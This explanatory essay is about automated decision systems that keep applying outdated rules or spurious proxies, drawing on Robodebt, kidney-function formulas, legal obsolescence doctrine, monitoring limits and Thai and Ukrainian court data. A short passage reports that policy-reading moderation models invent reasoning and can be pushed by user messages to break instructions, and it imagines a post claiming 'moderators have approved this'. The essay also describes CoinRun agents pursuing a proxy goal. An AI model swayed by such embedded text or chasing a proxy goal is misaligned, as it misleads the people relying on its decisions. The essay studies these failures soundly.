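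The work of writing rules depends on how much people have already written down. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without a legal expert. The complete program had about 500 rules. But the group never meant it for real use and tested it on only a few people's circumstances, so a dependable system would have taken more work. Where experts rely on habits they have never put into words, someone must first work out what those habits are, which Sergot and colleagues describe as a much more severe problem.

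### Robodebt

A written rule can use a bad proxy even when the law is clear. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch between the tax data and their reported earnings, the system could spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights, a practice called income averaging.

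Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $300 that fortnight. A student claims it for 16 fortnights while earning nothing, then stops claiming and works for 10 fortnights, earning $1,300 in each. The student's annual income is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight.

| | Earnings per fortnight while claiming | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit paid per fortnight | Overpayment in 16 fortnights |
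|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $500 | $400 | $500 | $1,600 |

The student owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $1,600. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned $500 every fortnight. It can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who claims all year, earns $600 in half of the fortnights and reports none of it receives $1,950 too much, but averaging their income to $300 a fortnight doesn't reveal this.

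Peter Whiteford, who analysed robodebt for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. This makes averaging a particularly bad proxy to use for people on benefits.

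In the Federal Court of Australia case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. It had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found in 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms".

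People could find this proxy without probing a neural network. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 but thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that". APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Yet the government continued with it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages. Bench-Capon is right that people can inspect and reject a written rule, but those in charge must be willing to do so. They also need to check the rule against facts from outside the system, in this case payslips.

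### Trained models that supply the facts

A system can combine the two approaches by using a trained model to extract the facts and a written rule to make the decision. The system that learned rules for the hospital-visit benefit from written case descriptions works this way. The nationality program gets facts such as William's status from its user, but a language model could extract them from scanned documents instead. An amendment to the Act would still require editing only the rules, unless it depended on a new kind of fact.

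Errors in the facts add up. If a decision depends on six facts and the model gets each right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right in only 89% of cases. Some of these errors will not affect the decision, but someone has to check the facts as well as the rules. The model can also rely on a spurious proxy when it determines the facts. If it wrongly infers from a foreign surname that a father is not settled in the UK, the program will correctly apply section 1(1) to a false finding. Its explanation will list that finding, so the family will have something specific to challenge.

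### Rules extracted from auditors' decisions

Zha and colleagues also tried to recover rules that experts had never written down. At a large Chinese parcel carrier, auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged goods. Software recorded two auditors at work, and a language model turned 476 of the records into a first set of rules. In each of eight rounds, the team then applied the rules to known cases, grouped the errors by cause (a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules in conflict) and corrected them. The final set had 62 rules.

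One error resembled the brake-light problem. The auditors' screen showed the current value of a liability code, which a reviewer might have just changed, so the rules treated a result of the review as a fact about the parcel. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in the round that exposed this error. The repaired rules instead relied on reviewers' comments about their actions, which are useful only if they are available before the system has to decide.

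Zha and colleagues tested the refined rules as instructions to Claude Opus 4.6. They also tested a version in ordinary program code, which the carrier ran for 22 days. Accuracy, in per cent:

| Test cases | Approve everything | Opus 4.6 without rules | Opus 4.6 with refined rules | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the code | 74.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 79.6 |
| 1,462 held out | 76.6 | – | – | 77.3 |
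| 894 from a recent week | 74.6 | – | – | 76.8 |
| 139 from the auditors' records | – | 82.7 | 77.2 | 74.1 |

The code did best on the cases used to develop it, but on the held-out cases it beat approving everything by less than one percentage point. This comparison slightly understates the code's value, because the code also found some of the appeals that auditors rejected, whereas approving everything finds none. On the 139 cases from the auditors' records, the code did worse than the language model with no rules. The refined rules did raise Opus's accuracy in categorizing these cases from 36.7% to 48.0%.

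The code does poorly on those cases partly because one rule approves any appeal the other rules leave undecided. Auditors approve about three-quarters of appeals, so this default is usually right, but it is based on how common approvals are rather than on the merits of each appeal. Someone reading the code can easily find this proxy, but it can fail in the same way as a learned one when the mix of cases changes. Sending the undecided cases to Opus instead lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 4.3 points because the model rejected too many of them.

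The results don't show that code is better than written instructions in general. The code had gained extra rules during the 22 days, so it differed from the instructions in content as well as form. The auditors also saw the system's recommendation before they decided, which may have made them agree with it more often. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to measure accuracy.

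Automation has made extracting rules much cheaper. A fully automated version of the eight rounds cost $5–$10 in computing, compared with about 70 hours of experts' time, and Opus averaged 80.6% accuracy on the 139 cases with the resulting rules. But giving Opus the first, unrefined set of rules lowered its accuracy on those cases from 82.7% to 74.1%. The researchers think strong models follow explicit rules even when they would be more accurate without them.

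### Models that read the policy when they decide

A language model can also apply a policy that nobody has translated into code. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two content moderation models that take a written policy and a post as input and return a classification with their reasoning. An ordinary moderation classifier infers a policy from labelled examples, as the bank's model does from loan decisions, so changing the policy means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderator can edit the written policy and use the new version immediately.

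OpenAI's main test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the larger model's predecessor without the special training. This is a demanding measure. With five policies, a model that was right about each 86% of the time, independently, would score only about 47%. On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%. (F1 is high only if a model finds most of the harmful posts and raises few false alarms.)

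The models are slow and expensive to run on every post, so for some risks OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to select posts for a similar internal model to check against the policy. This can undo part of the benefit of an editable policy, because if the policy starts to cover a new kind of post that the classifiers don't select, the internal model won't check those posts.

A model that reads a policy may also fail to follow it. OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can include invented content, such as language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. The posts themselves can also interfere. In a test of chat use, for which OpenAI does not recommend the models, a user's message tried to make them break an instruction. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. A post that includes "moderators have approved this" might influence such a model but would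 have no effect on a Prolog rule that doesn't mention approval.

These models have learned from past judgements as well. OpenAI trained the internal version by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions under the company's policies. A model trained this way might apply a policy it learned in training even when the written policy it is given differs. Neither of OpenAI's two documents reports a test that changes one clause of a policy and checks whether the model's decisions change with it.

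In the hearsay experiment, the models' answers depended heavily on how the rules were worded, which is indirect evidence that models respond to revised text. After the first revision of the rules, accuracy on statements offered for some purpose other than proving their truth fell by 36 to 50 points. The second revision raised it to between 86% and 100%. But both revisions were attempts to state the ordinary law of evidence better, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new rule contradicts what a model learned in training.

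A direct test of whether a model follows a written policy would have it classify the same posts under two versions of that policy. Suppose a gaming forum bans all discussion of cheating, then allows it for single-player games. The test would use posts about cheating in single-player games. A model that follows the text would change its answer on every post, while one that relies on its training would give the same answer twice. An ordinary test could easily miss this difference, because if such posts make up 2% of the forum, a model that ignores the amendment but is otherwise perfect still scores 98%.

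## What it means for a rule to outlive its cause

When the gaming forum allows talk of cheating in single-player games, its old ban ends on the day the rule is amended. Many rules have no such end date. Circumstances change and the rule loses its point, but nobody repeals it and people keep applying it. Whether such a rule has outlived its cause depends on what the cause was, which might be the purpose the rule served, the legal authority behind it, or the mechanism that linked its conditions to an outcome.

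### Purpose, authority and mechanism

Suppose a regulator had imposed the bank's income threshold of three times the instalment. The rule's authority would be the regulation, its purpose would be to protect the bank from losses, and its mechanism would be that people with little money left over tend to miss payments. If the regulator withdrew the regulation, these people would still miss payments and the bank would still want to avoid losses. If the government guaranteed every loan, the bank would have no losses to avoid, but the regulation would stand and the same people would miss payments. If the government instead paid the instalments of anyone in hardship, a low income would no longer lead to missed payments, but the regulation and its purpose would remain.

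Each kind of ending also occurs in real law. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviews 62 works on obsolete rules and gives an example of an expired purpose. Under an 1872 California provision, a child born to a wife who lived with her husband was legally his unless he was impotent, and nobody could dispute it. The provision presumably spared families speculation about paternity, which was hard to establish until blood tests, and later DNA tests, made it much easier. The provision was still law after that, and husbands were presumably still the fathers in most cases. But someone who thinks it also protected children from losing a father would say its purpose survived the tests.

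A Thai case shows more clearly how a rule can lose its authority. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a woman who claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. Thailand's Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the Social Security Act did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. The narrower rule lost its authority, but any reasons for paying only the closest family were as good as they had been a year earlier.

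A rule can stop working while it is still in force and its purpose still matters. New York requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel so that they can react quickly. The law still applies and people still want to avoid collisions, but in a car that steers itself, keeping a hand on the wheel may not help.

Of the three, only the mechanism matters for a model that just predicts. *The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan, 2022) cites the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's two conditions for machine learning, that there is a pattern to observe and that it repeats in a sufficiently similar context. The district rule met both until the new employer came to Z, and then it failed the second.

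Salvador sorts obsolete rules differently, into those that people stop obeying, those that no longer achieve their aim, those whose aim has expired and those that now do harm. The list omits loss of authority because a repealed rule is no longer law, and so isn't obsolete in this sense. For a model trained on old decisions, however, a repealed rule can be as much of a problem as an obsolete one.

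### Schauer on rules that bind without their reasons

*Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) gives reasons to hesitate before dropping a rule that no longer serves a purpose. Schauer, a legal scholar, treats a rule as an entrenched generalisation, meaning that people follow it even where its justification doesn't apply.

A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, but it does this imperfectly, since some 15-year-olds are responsible and some adults are not. An official could treat the limit as a rule of thumb and license a responsible 15-year-old, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. An official who makes rule-based decisions would refuse, because they treat being under 16 as a reason to refuse whatever the applicant is like. The age limit is a rule only if officials treat it in this second way, so whether a generalisation is a rule depends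 on how the people who apply it treat it.

DeCew (1994), in a review of Schauer's *Playing By the Rules*, recounts a well-known example in which a war memorial that includes a vehicle is proposed for a park that bans vehicles. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought the ban should yield, because the memorial would not disturb the peace. Schauer holds that the ban still provides a reason to keep the memorial out.

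On this account, every rule misfires in some cases, and a rule that has outlived its purpose differs only in that it misfires in most. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), an article that summarises the book, gives as one example the US Constitution's guarantee of a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, which was a much larger sum in 1791. Congress still cannot raise the figure by ordinary legislation, because the power to apply a rule does not include the power to revise it.

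Schauer gives two main reasons for following rules that sometimes lead to bad decisions. One is that officials who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes. If a rule produces six bad decisions in a thousand and officials using their own judgement produce ten, following the rule is better overall, even though each of the six looks avoidable. The other is that rules allocate power. They leave some decisions to a legislature rather than a police officer, even if the officer would occasionally decide better.

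The failure of a rule's mechanism affects these reasons differently. Suppose the rule used to produce six bad decisions in a thousand and now produces forty, while officials using their own judgement would still produce ten. The argument from error now favours letting officials depart from the rule. The argument from power is unchanged, because a police officer doesn't acquire a legislature's authority when a statute stops working well.

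Schauer accepts that rules can sometimes be overridden. In American law, a judge normally follows the applicable rule but can set it aside for a very strong reason. In *United States v. Locke*, the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "before December 31" against people who filed on December 31, although the wording was obviously a drafting mistake. DeCew expects many readers will still prefer Fuller's view that a law's purpose comes first.

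### The maxim that a law ends with its reason

Under the old legal maxim *cessante ratione legis, cessat ipsa lex*, a law ceases when the reason for it ceases. The Mississippi Supreme Court applied the maxim in 1917 to a rule that marriage revoked a woman's earlier will. The rule existed because a wife lost control of her will. Statutes had since given married women full power to make and change wills, so the court held that the rule no longer applied.

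In *Funk v. United States* (1933), the US Supreme Court dropped a rule that barred a wife from testifying for her husband at his criminal trial. Courts had feared that she would lie because she had a stake in the verdict. But by then the defendant himself could testify, and his stake was greater. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, stressed that Congress had not legislated on the question. He also quoted an Indiana decision that applies the maxim, that a rule ends when its reason ends, even to rules that never had a good reason.

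Courts can also apply the maxim to their own reading of a statute. Maine required residents to "bring in" a list of their property before they could challenge a tax assessment, and an 1854 decision took this to mean delivering it in person. In *Perry v. Inhabitants of Town of Lincolnville*, Justice Fellows (1950) found that reading sensible for its time, when many communities had no mail service and assessors could hardly question someone who wasn't there. By 1950, assessors could write or telephone, so the court overruled the old decision and accepted a list sent by registered mail. The statute and its purpose, a correct assessment, had not changed, but delivery in person was no longer needed to make questioning practical.

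Statutes are harder to remove. In the 1950s, prosecutors in Washington, DC, charged a restaurant company under local Acts of 1872 and 1873 with refusing to serve Black customers. The authorities had long failed to enforce the Acts, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1953, in an opinion by Justice Douglas, that disuse had not repealed them. A neglected law may still serve a purpose. These Acts were needed as much as when they were passed, because restaurants were still turning people away for their race.

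Legislatures therefore do much of the work of removing obsolete statutes. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Background to statute law revision*, UK repeal bills have removed more than 3,000 whole Acts since 1965, including some that still had legal effect but whose purpose had gone or was being met in another way. Usually no single event makes a statute obsolete. Age is also a poor guide, because much of English property law still relies on medieval statutes such as *Quia Emptores*, from 1290.

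Some scholars would give courts a larger role. Guido Calabresi proposed in 1982 that judges be able to revise obsolete statutes as they revise precedents. Salvador reports that critics objected to the power this would give judges and that US courts never fully adopted the proposal. Davies (1979), in *The Nonprimacy of Statutes Act*, had drafted a bill that would let courts limit or even overrule any statute twenty years after its enactment. These proposals and Schauer's account all start from the observation that a statute's authority can outlast its purpose, but they differ over who may act when that happens.

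### A proxy that nobody adopted

The district rule exists only because the factory closed and low incomes followed. Nobody at the bank decided that living in district Z should count against an applicant, and the rule has no purpose or authority of its own.

Schauer's account covers only rules that have a justification, which excludes the district rule. That rule is closer to what he calls a descriptive generalisation, such as "Swiss cheese has holes". Yet the model applies it more rigidly than most officials apply a statute, since it never checks whether the applicant can afford the loan. The maxim doesn't fit well either, because the factory closure was never a reason to refuse anyone. At most, the Indiana court's extended version of the maxim applies, and that would have ruled out the proxy from the start.

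Arguably, then, persistence is sometimes a virtue in a rule but never in a spurious proxy. A rule that stays in place can protect people from officials' mistakes, leave changes to those entitled to make them and let everyone plan ahead. The district rule does none of this, because nobody compared its errors with those of an alternative, nobody with authority chose it, and applicants can't plan around a rule they don't know exists. Once incomes in Z recover, keeping the rule does harm and has no benefit to offset it.

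A defender of the bank could reply that the bank did adopt the *model*, since its managers tested it, approved it and told the loan officers to use it. Schauer's argument from error depends on how many mistakes each procedure produces, not on where the generalisation came from. If the model makes six mistakes in a thousand and officers who override it whenever they disagree make ten, an officer who thinks it has misjudged the commuter G should perhaps follow it anyway. Consistency is another reason to follow the model, since applicants in the same position then get the same answer whichever officer they see.

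This objection is right about the officers. A bank may reasonably restrict their overrides between model reviews, even though some proxies will survive until the next review. But the bank can revise the model at any time, so the argument from power gives it no reason to keep a proxy it has discovered. Its managers also approved the model based on the 97% accuracy measured before incomes in Z recovered, and they did not know about the district rule. If they find out and keep the rule, they have adopted it and owe applicants a reason for it.

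### The race coefficient in kidney-function formulas

The distinctions are harder to apply to a formula that doctors used for two decades. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A formula published in 1999 multiplied the estimate by about 1.2 if the patient was Black. Its 2009 successor used 1.159, and a 2021 equation left race out.

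The multiplier could delay a patient's treatment. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR is 20 or lower. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the 2009 multiplier had an official estimate of 20.9, and couldn't start building up waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

The multiplier lost its authority in 2021, when a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended the new equation. That authority had come from professional recommendation, not statute. The multiplier's purpose remained, since doctors still need accurate estimates.

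In the American studies behind the formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that explanation was thin, and race is a crude proxy for muscle mass. Studies in several African countries found the formulas more accurate without the multiplier. Because the link between race and creatinine depends so much on the population, it is weak evidence that the multiplier reflects a biological constant.

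But the association was still present in the American data in 2021. In its developers' tests, the new equation underestimated GFR by a median of 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The 2009 equation had overestimated GFR by 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Removing race therefore changed the direction of the error for Black patients and made the error larger for others.

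The main change in 2021 was in the profession's judgement about whether the statistical association justified treating patients differently by race. The association was real in the populations studied, but the stated reason had never been well supported. The cause therefore did not end as the factory closure's effect on Z did. The case is closest to the Indiana court's second category, a rule whose reason turns out to have been poor all along.

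The rule behind decisions made before 2021 used race, so race was not a spurious proxy for a model trained to copy them. Suppose a hospital trains such a model on past decisions about who could start building up waiting time, with creatinine, age, sex and race as inputs. The model will learn something like the multiplier and keep turning away the patient whose estimate should be 18. The old refusals are now outdated labels, and deleting race from the inputs does not correct them. The training data would then contain similar patients with conflicting decisions, and the model might predict something in between or reconstruct race from surnames and postcodes if it has them.

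A model that received the laboratory's GFR estimate as its input would have much less trouble, because it would have learned to accept patients at 20 or below, and its decisions would change when the laboratory switched formulas. But the multiplier's effect can remain in other data fields, such as waiting time. From January 2023, US transplant programmes had to restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost because of the multiplier. A model trained on the uncorrected waiting times would reproduce the loss even if its inputs included neither race nor creatinine.

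### How often the law behind decisions changes

Authority is the easiest of the three causes to track, because amendments and repeals have dates. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 79,394 of the decisions (50.7%), at least one cited provision had since changed.

| Court | Decisions | Cited law since amended (%) | Cited law since repealed (%) |
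|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 56.1 | 11.0 |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 2.7 | 59.8 |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 26.2 | 16.4 |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 19.3 | 3.9 |

A decision with both kinds of change counts as repealed. The Constitutional Court's figure is high because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and 2017. Half of the decisions from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years. Of the 1,031 Acts that Parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amended or repealed earlier ones.

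The share of decisions that would come out differently today may be less than half, because a decision that cites ten sections counts as affected if one of them changed, and many amendments alter only the wording. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined this in a benchmark of 1,670 questions drawn from the decisions. Of the 759 questions that relied on amended law, 428 involved a change to the rule that determined the answer, and 331 involved only a change of wording.

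Edits that changed the rule tended to be larger, but a small edit could be enough. An amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", and buyers affected by section 114 lost their protection. Other edits changed only the wording. A new text on divorce divides marital property equally between "each spouse" instead of between the man and the woman, which leaves the shares as they were.

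If the same proportion held for all the decisions, about 20% would rest on an amended rule and another 15% on repealed law, or roughly a third in total. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose difficult cases for the benchmark and balanced them by whether the law had changed, so they are not typical. For the same reason, the benchmark's figure for narcotics cases, 69 of 74 resting on law since repealed, can't be read as the rate for all narcotics decisions. The estimate is also rough because a new statute may repeat a rule from the one it repealed.

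The researchers also tested how language models perform when given the wrong version of the law. They gave 13 models the sections each court had cited, once as they stood on the day of the decision and once in their current form. On a ten-point scale used for Thai bar examinations, the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points where the rule had changed and made no difference where only the wording had changed. Where the law had been repealed and there was no current text to supply, scores fell by 0.79 points.

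These models applied new law to old cases, the reverse of what a model trained on old decisions does, but the result is still relevant to checking that kind of model. Where the rule had changed, these models cited almost the same sections whichever version they read, so a reviewer who looked only at section numbers would have missed most of the errors.

The Thai count may also miss some changes because it treats a section as current if its text is the same. In Maine, for example, the words "bring in" stayed in the statute while the court changed what taxpayers had to do.

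## Why a trained model keeps applying an outdated rule

A Maine assessor who read the 1950 judgment could start accepting property lists by post the next day, but a model trained on assessors' earlier decisions would keep rejecting them. The model's weights contain no reason for the rejections that a court could overturn, and the model gives the same output for the same list. Once it handles every list, assessors no longer add new decisions to the records that could be used to correct it.

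### The weights hold the link without its cause

The loan model adds 1,000 to the score of anyone from district Z because refusals were common there in the past decisions it was trained on. Nothing in the model represents the factory. When a new employer moves in, applicants' incomes rise, which lowers their scores, but the model still adds the 1,000. Until someone retrains it, applicants with the same income, instalment and district will get the same score in any year.

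Giving the model the missing fact may not help. The bank could add a feature that is 1 when the factory is open and 0 when it is closed. If all the records date from after the closure, this feature is always 0. In a weighted sum, its weight is then always multiplied by 0, so no training case changes that weight. To learn that the district matters only while the factory is closed, a model would need records from both periods and a way to combine the district and factory features.

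A lending manual doesn't update itself either, but if it gives the factory's closure as the reason for extra checks on Z, an officer who hears about the new employer knows which instruction to question.

### When the mix of cases stays the same

Lenders often monitor a model by comparing recent applications and scores with those from the training period. This is convenient because it needs no labels, which take 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer credit, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). But it cannot detect a change in the correct answers if the mix of applications stays the same.

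Suppose the bank lowers its threshold from three times the instalment to twice, and the same sorts of people keep applying. The model computes a score f(x) from each applicant's features x, and a monitor computes some statistic T from the features and scores of the month's N applicants. The scores depend only on the features, so T is a function of x₁, …, x_N alone. Because the same sorts of people apply, the features have the same distribution as before, and so does T. An alarm based on T that goes off by mistake in 5% of ordinary months will therefore go off in 5% of the months after the change, and detects the change no better than chance.

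*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank company shares. The same argument applies to a model's confidence, which is also a function of the features, so the model is as confident in its outdated answers as it was when they were correct.

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026), Solozobov tested whether monitors could detect a change in labels when the features stayed the same, using 590,540 online transactions. A simple fraud model was trained on the first 30 days, and monitors tracked its scores, features and uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods. Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2% in the last period. In that period, the model's F1 score was 0.008, compared with 0.142 on the original labels. The monitors gave the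 same readings as on the unaltered data and detected the change in none of the five periods. When Solozobov instead added noise to three features, the monitors detected the change in all five.

The result had to be zero because monitors can't respond to labels they never receive, so the experiment illustrates the proof but adds little evidence for it. Solozobov's companion study of 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, is more informative about alarms that do go off. Noise in the features produced the same readings whether or not the default labels had also changed. Even in the unaltered data, all four monitors exceeded their limits from 2012 onwards because borrowers had changed so much since 2008. An alarm therefore shows that the applicants have changed, but not whether the correct decisions have changed too.

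Solozobov considers disagreement among several models a promising extra signal. The proof also applies to this signal if all the models are fixed, because their disagreement rate is also a function of the features. A second model helps only if its training labels are more recent.

The proof applies only if the mix of cases stays the same, but a recovery in Z would change applicants' recorded incomes. It also covers only information in the applicants' files, and someone at the bank could hear elsewhere about a new threshold or a new employer.

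### Refusals that prevent their own correction

New labels would reveal the change, but the model's decisions can prevent them from being collected. Suppose the bank made 300 loans in Z after the factory closed and 90 of the borrowers, or 30%, defaulted. A model trained on repayment predicts a 30% risk for Z, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. Then the factory reopens and the true risk in Z falls to 5%. The bank makes no loans there, so it gets no new repayment data. Even if it retrains the model every year, its only evidence about Z is still the 300 old loans, and the prediction stays at 30%.

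Mistaken approvals are different, because the bank finds out about them when borrowers default.

To find out whether the risk had changed, the bank could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants from Z. About 30 would default if the risk were still 30%, and about five if it had fallen to 5%. If the bank concluded that the risk had fallen whenever 15 or fewer defaulted, it would be wrong less than once in a thousand trials in either case. Five defaults would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%, which would rule out the old risk but not quite show that the new one is below the bank's limit. The bank would learn much less from ten loans, because even at the new risk there would be a 40% chance of at least one default.

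The trial costs money if nothing has changed, and the bank has to wait for the loans to mature. The bank also must not simply add the results to its old records. The old and new loans together include 95 defaults out of 400, or 24%, so a model retrained on all of them would still refuse everyone in Z.

Lending Club's 2012 records contain a real gap like this one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications, of which 180,903 (46%) came from applicants with credit scores below 660. None of these led to a loan, so the records can't be used to tell how many of these applicants would have repaid. A fixed lending policy can create such a gap, just as a trained model can.

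*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes groups that a model keeps rejecting even after updates, so they never enter its training data. People without a credit history are an example, because they can't build one while lenders refuse them. The same can happen in drug discovery, where a compound the model rates as unpromising never gets the laboratory test that might prove the model wrong.

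A decision can also change the outcome. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the example of a lender that accepts a risky-looking applicant but charges a higher interest rate. Suppose 5% of borrowers in district Z would default at the normal interest rate, but 12% would at the higher one because the instalments are larger. If the bank charges them the higher rate, its new labels from Z will seem to confirm that the district is risky.

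*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can happen in medicine. When doctors use a model, they can harm a group of patients without reducing the model's predictive power. For example, they may withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, who then do badly. The paper also shows that if a model's predicted risks are accurate both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and so was useless for their decisions. Good accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a model is helping.

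Refusals do not always prevent learning. In *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), simulated lenders learned from the loans they made. With a fixed pool of applicants, lenders that took some chances in order to learn found the best model, while a lender that always chose the most promising applicants did not. With a steady flow of new applicants, that lender could also do well, because the variety of applicants provided some of the exploration. But new applicants from Z wouldn't help the bank learn as long as it refused them all.

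### Cases on which the old and new rules disagree

A fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model is applying an outdated rule, since the newer cases may be harder or contain things absent from its training data. Better evidence comes from comparing its accuracy on cases where the old and new rules give different answers with its accuracy on similar cases where they agree.

Suppose the bank has lowered its threshold from three times the instalment to twice, and tests two models on 1,000 new applications:

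| Income ÷ instalment | Applications | Old rule | New rule | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 100 | Refuse | Refuse | 100% | 85% |
| From 2 to below 3 | 150 | Refuse | Grant | 0% | 85% |
| 3 or more | 750 | Grant | Grant | 100% | 85% |

Both models are right 85% of the time, but Model A still applies the old threshold. Model B makes mistakes everywhere, perhaps because the bank has redesigned its application form. When there are only two possible decisions, any error in the middle row matches the old rule, so the tester needs to compare that row with the others. When there are more than two, the tester can also check whether the wrong answers are the ones the old rule would give.

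An early demonstration of this kind used the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right always led towards the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random positions, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

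Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from a loss of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. Models A and B differ in a similar way. The overall score is again a poor guide, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters.

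Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. These exceptions separate the coin from its usual position, just as well-paid applicants from Z would separate low income from Z in the bank's records. In the 2023 study, an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards, also went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. This doesn't contradict the proof about monitoring, because moving the coin changes the agent's inputs.

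Few legal benchmarks test whether models apply outdated rules. Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and point out that reported scores reflect the current law, even when a benchmark was built from past court decisions. *LawShift*, a benchmark for predicting judgments, tests models on 31 types of statutory change and found significant limitations in all five models it evaluated. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes LawShift as the first benchmark designed for statutory amendments and summarises its finding as models falling back on outdated legal concepts from their training data.

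*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 contract-law cases. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, answered all 20 cases on contract formation correctly. Of the ten cases on India's 2018 amendment to the Specific Relief Act and related developments, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The errors tended to reproduce the law from before the amendment, which is better evidence that the chatbots were applying an outdated rule than the lower score is. But ten cases are very few, and the study had no equally difficult cases unaffected by the amendment for comparison.

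### Ukrainian court decisions before and during the war

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured much larger changes over time, using 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukraine. They cover the years before the war (2008–2013), the period after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021) and the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Four neural models read the facts of a case and predicted whether the court granted the claim, dismissed it or granted part of it. Two were general multilingual models, and two had been pretrained on legal texts. Ovcharov trained each on one period and tested it on all three. The macro-F1 scores for the first and last periods were:

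| Model | Trained 2008–13, tested 2008–13 | Trained 2008–13, tested 2022–26 | Trained 2022–26, tested 2022–26 | Trained 2022–26, tested 2008–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 69.3 |
| General, large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Legal, base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 52.4 |
| Legal, large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 50.6 |

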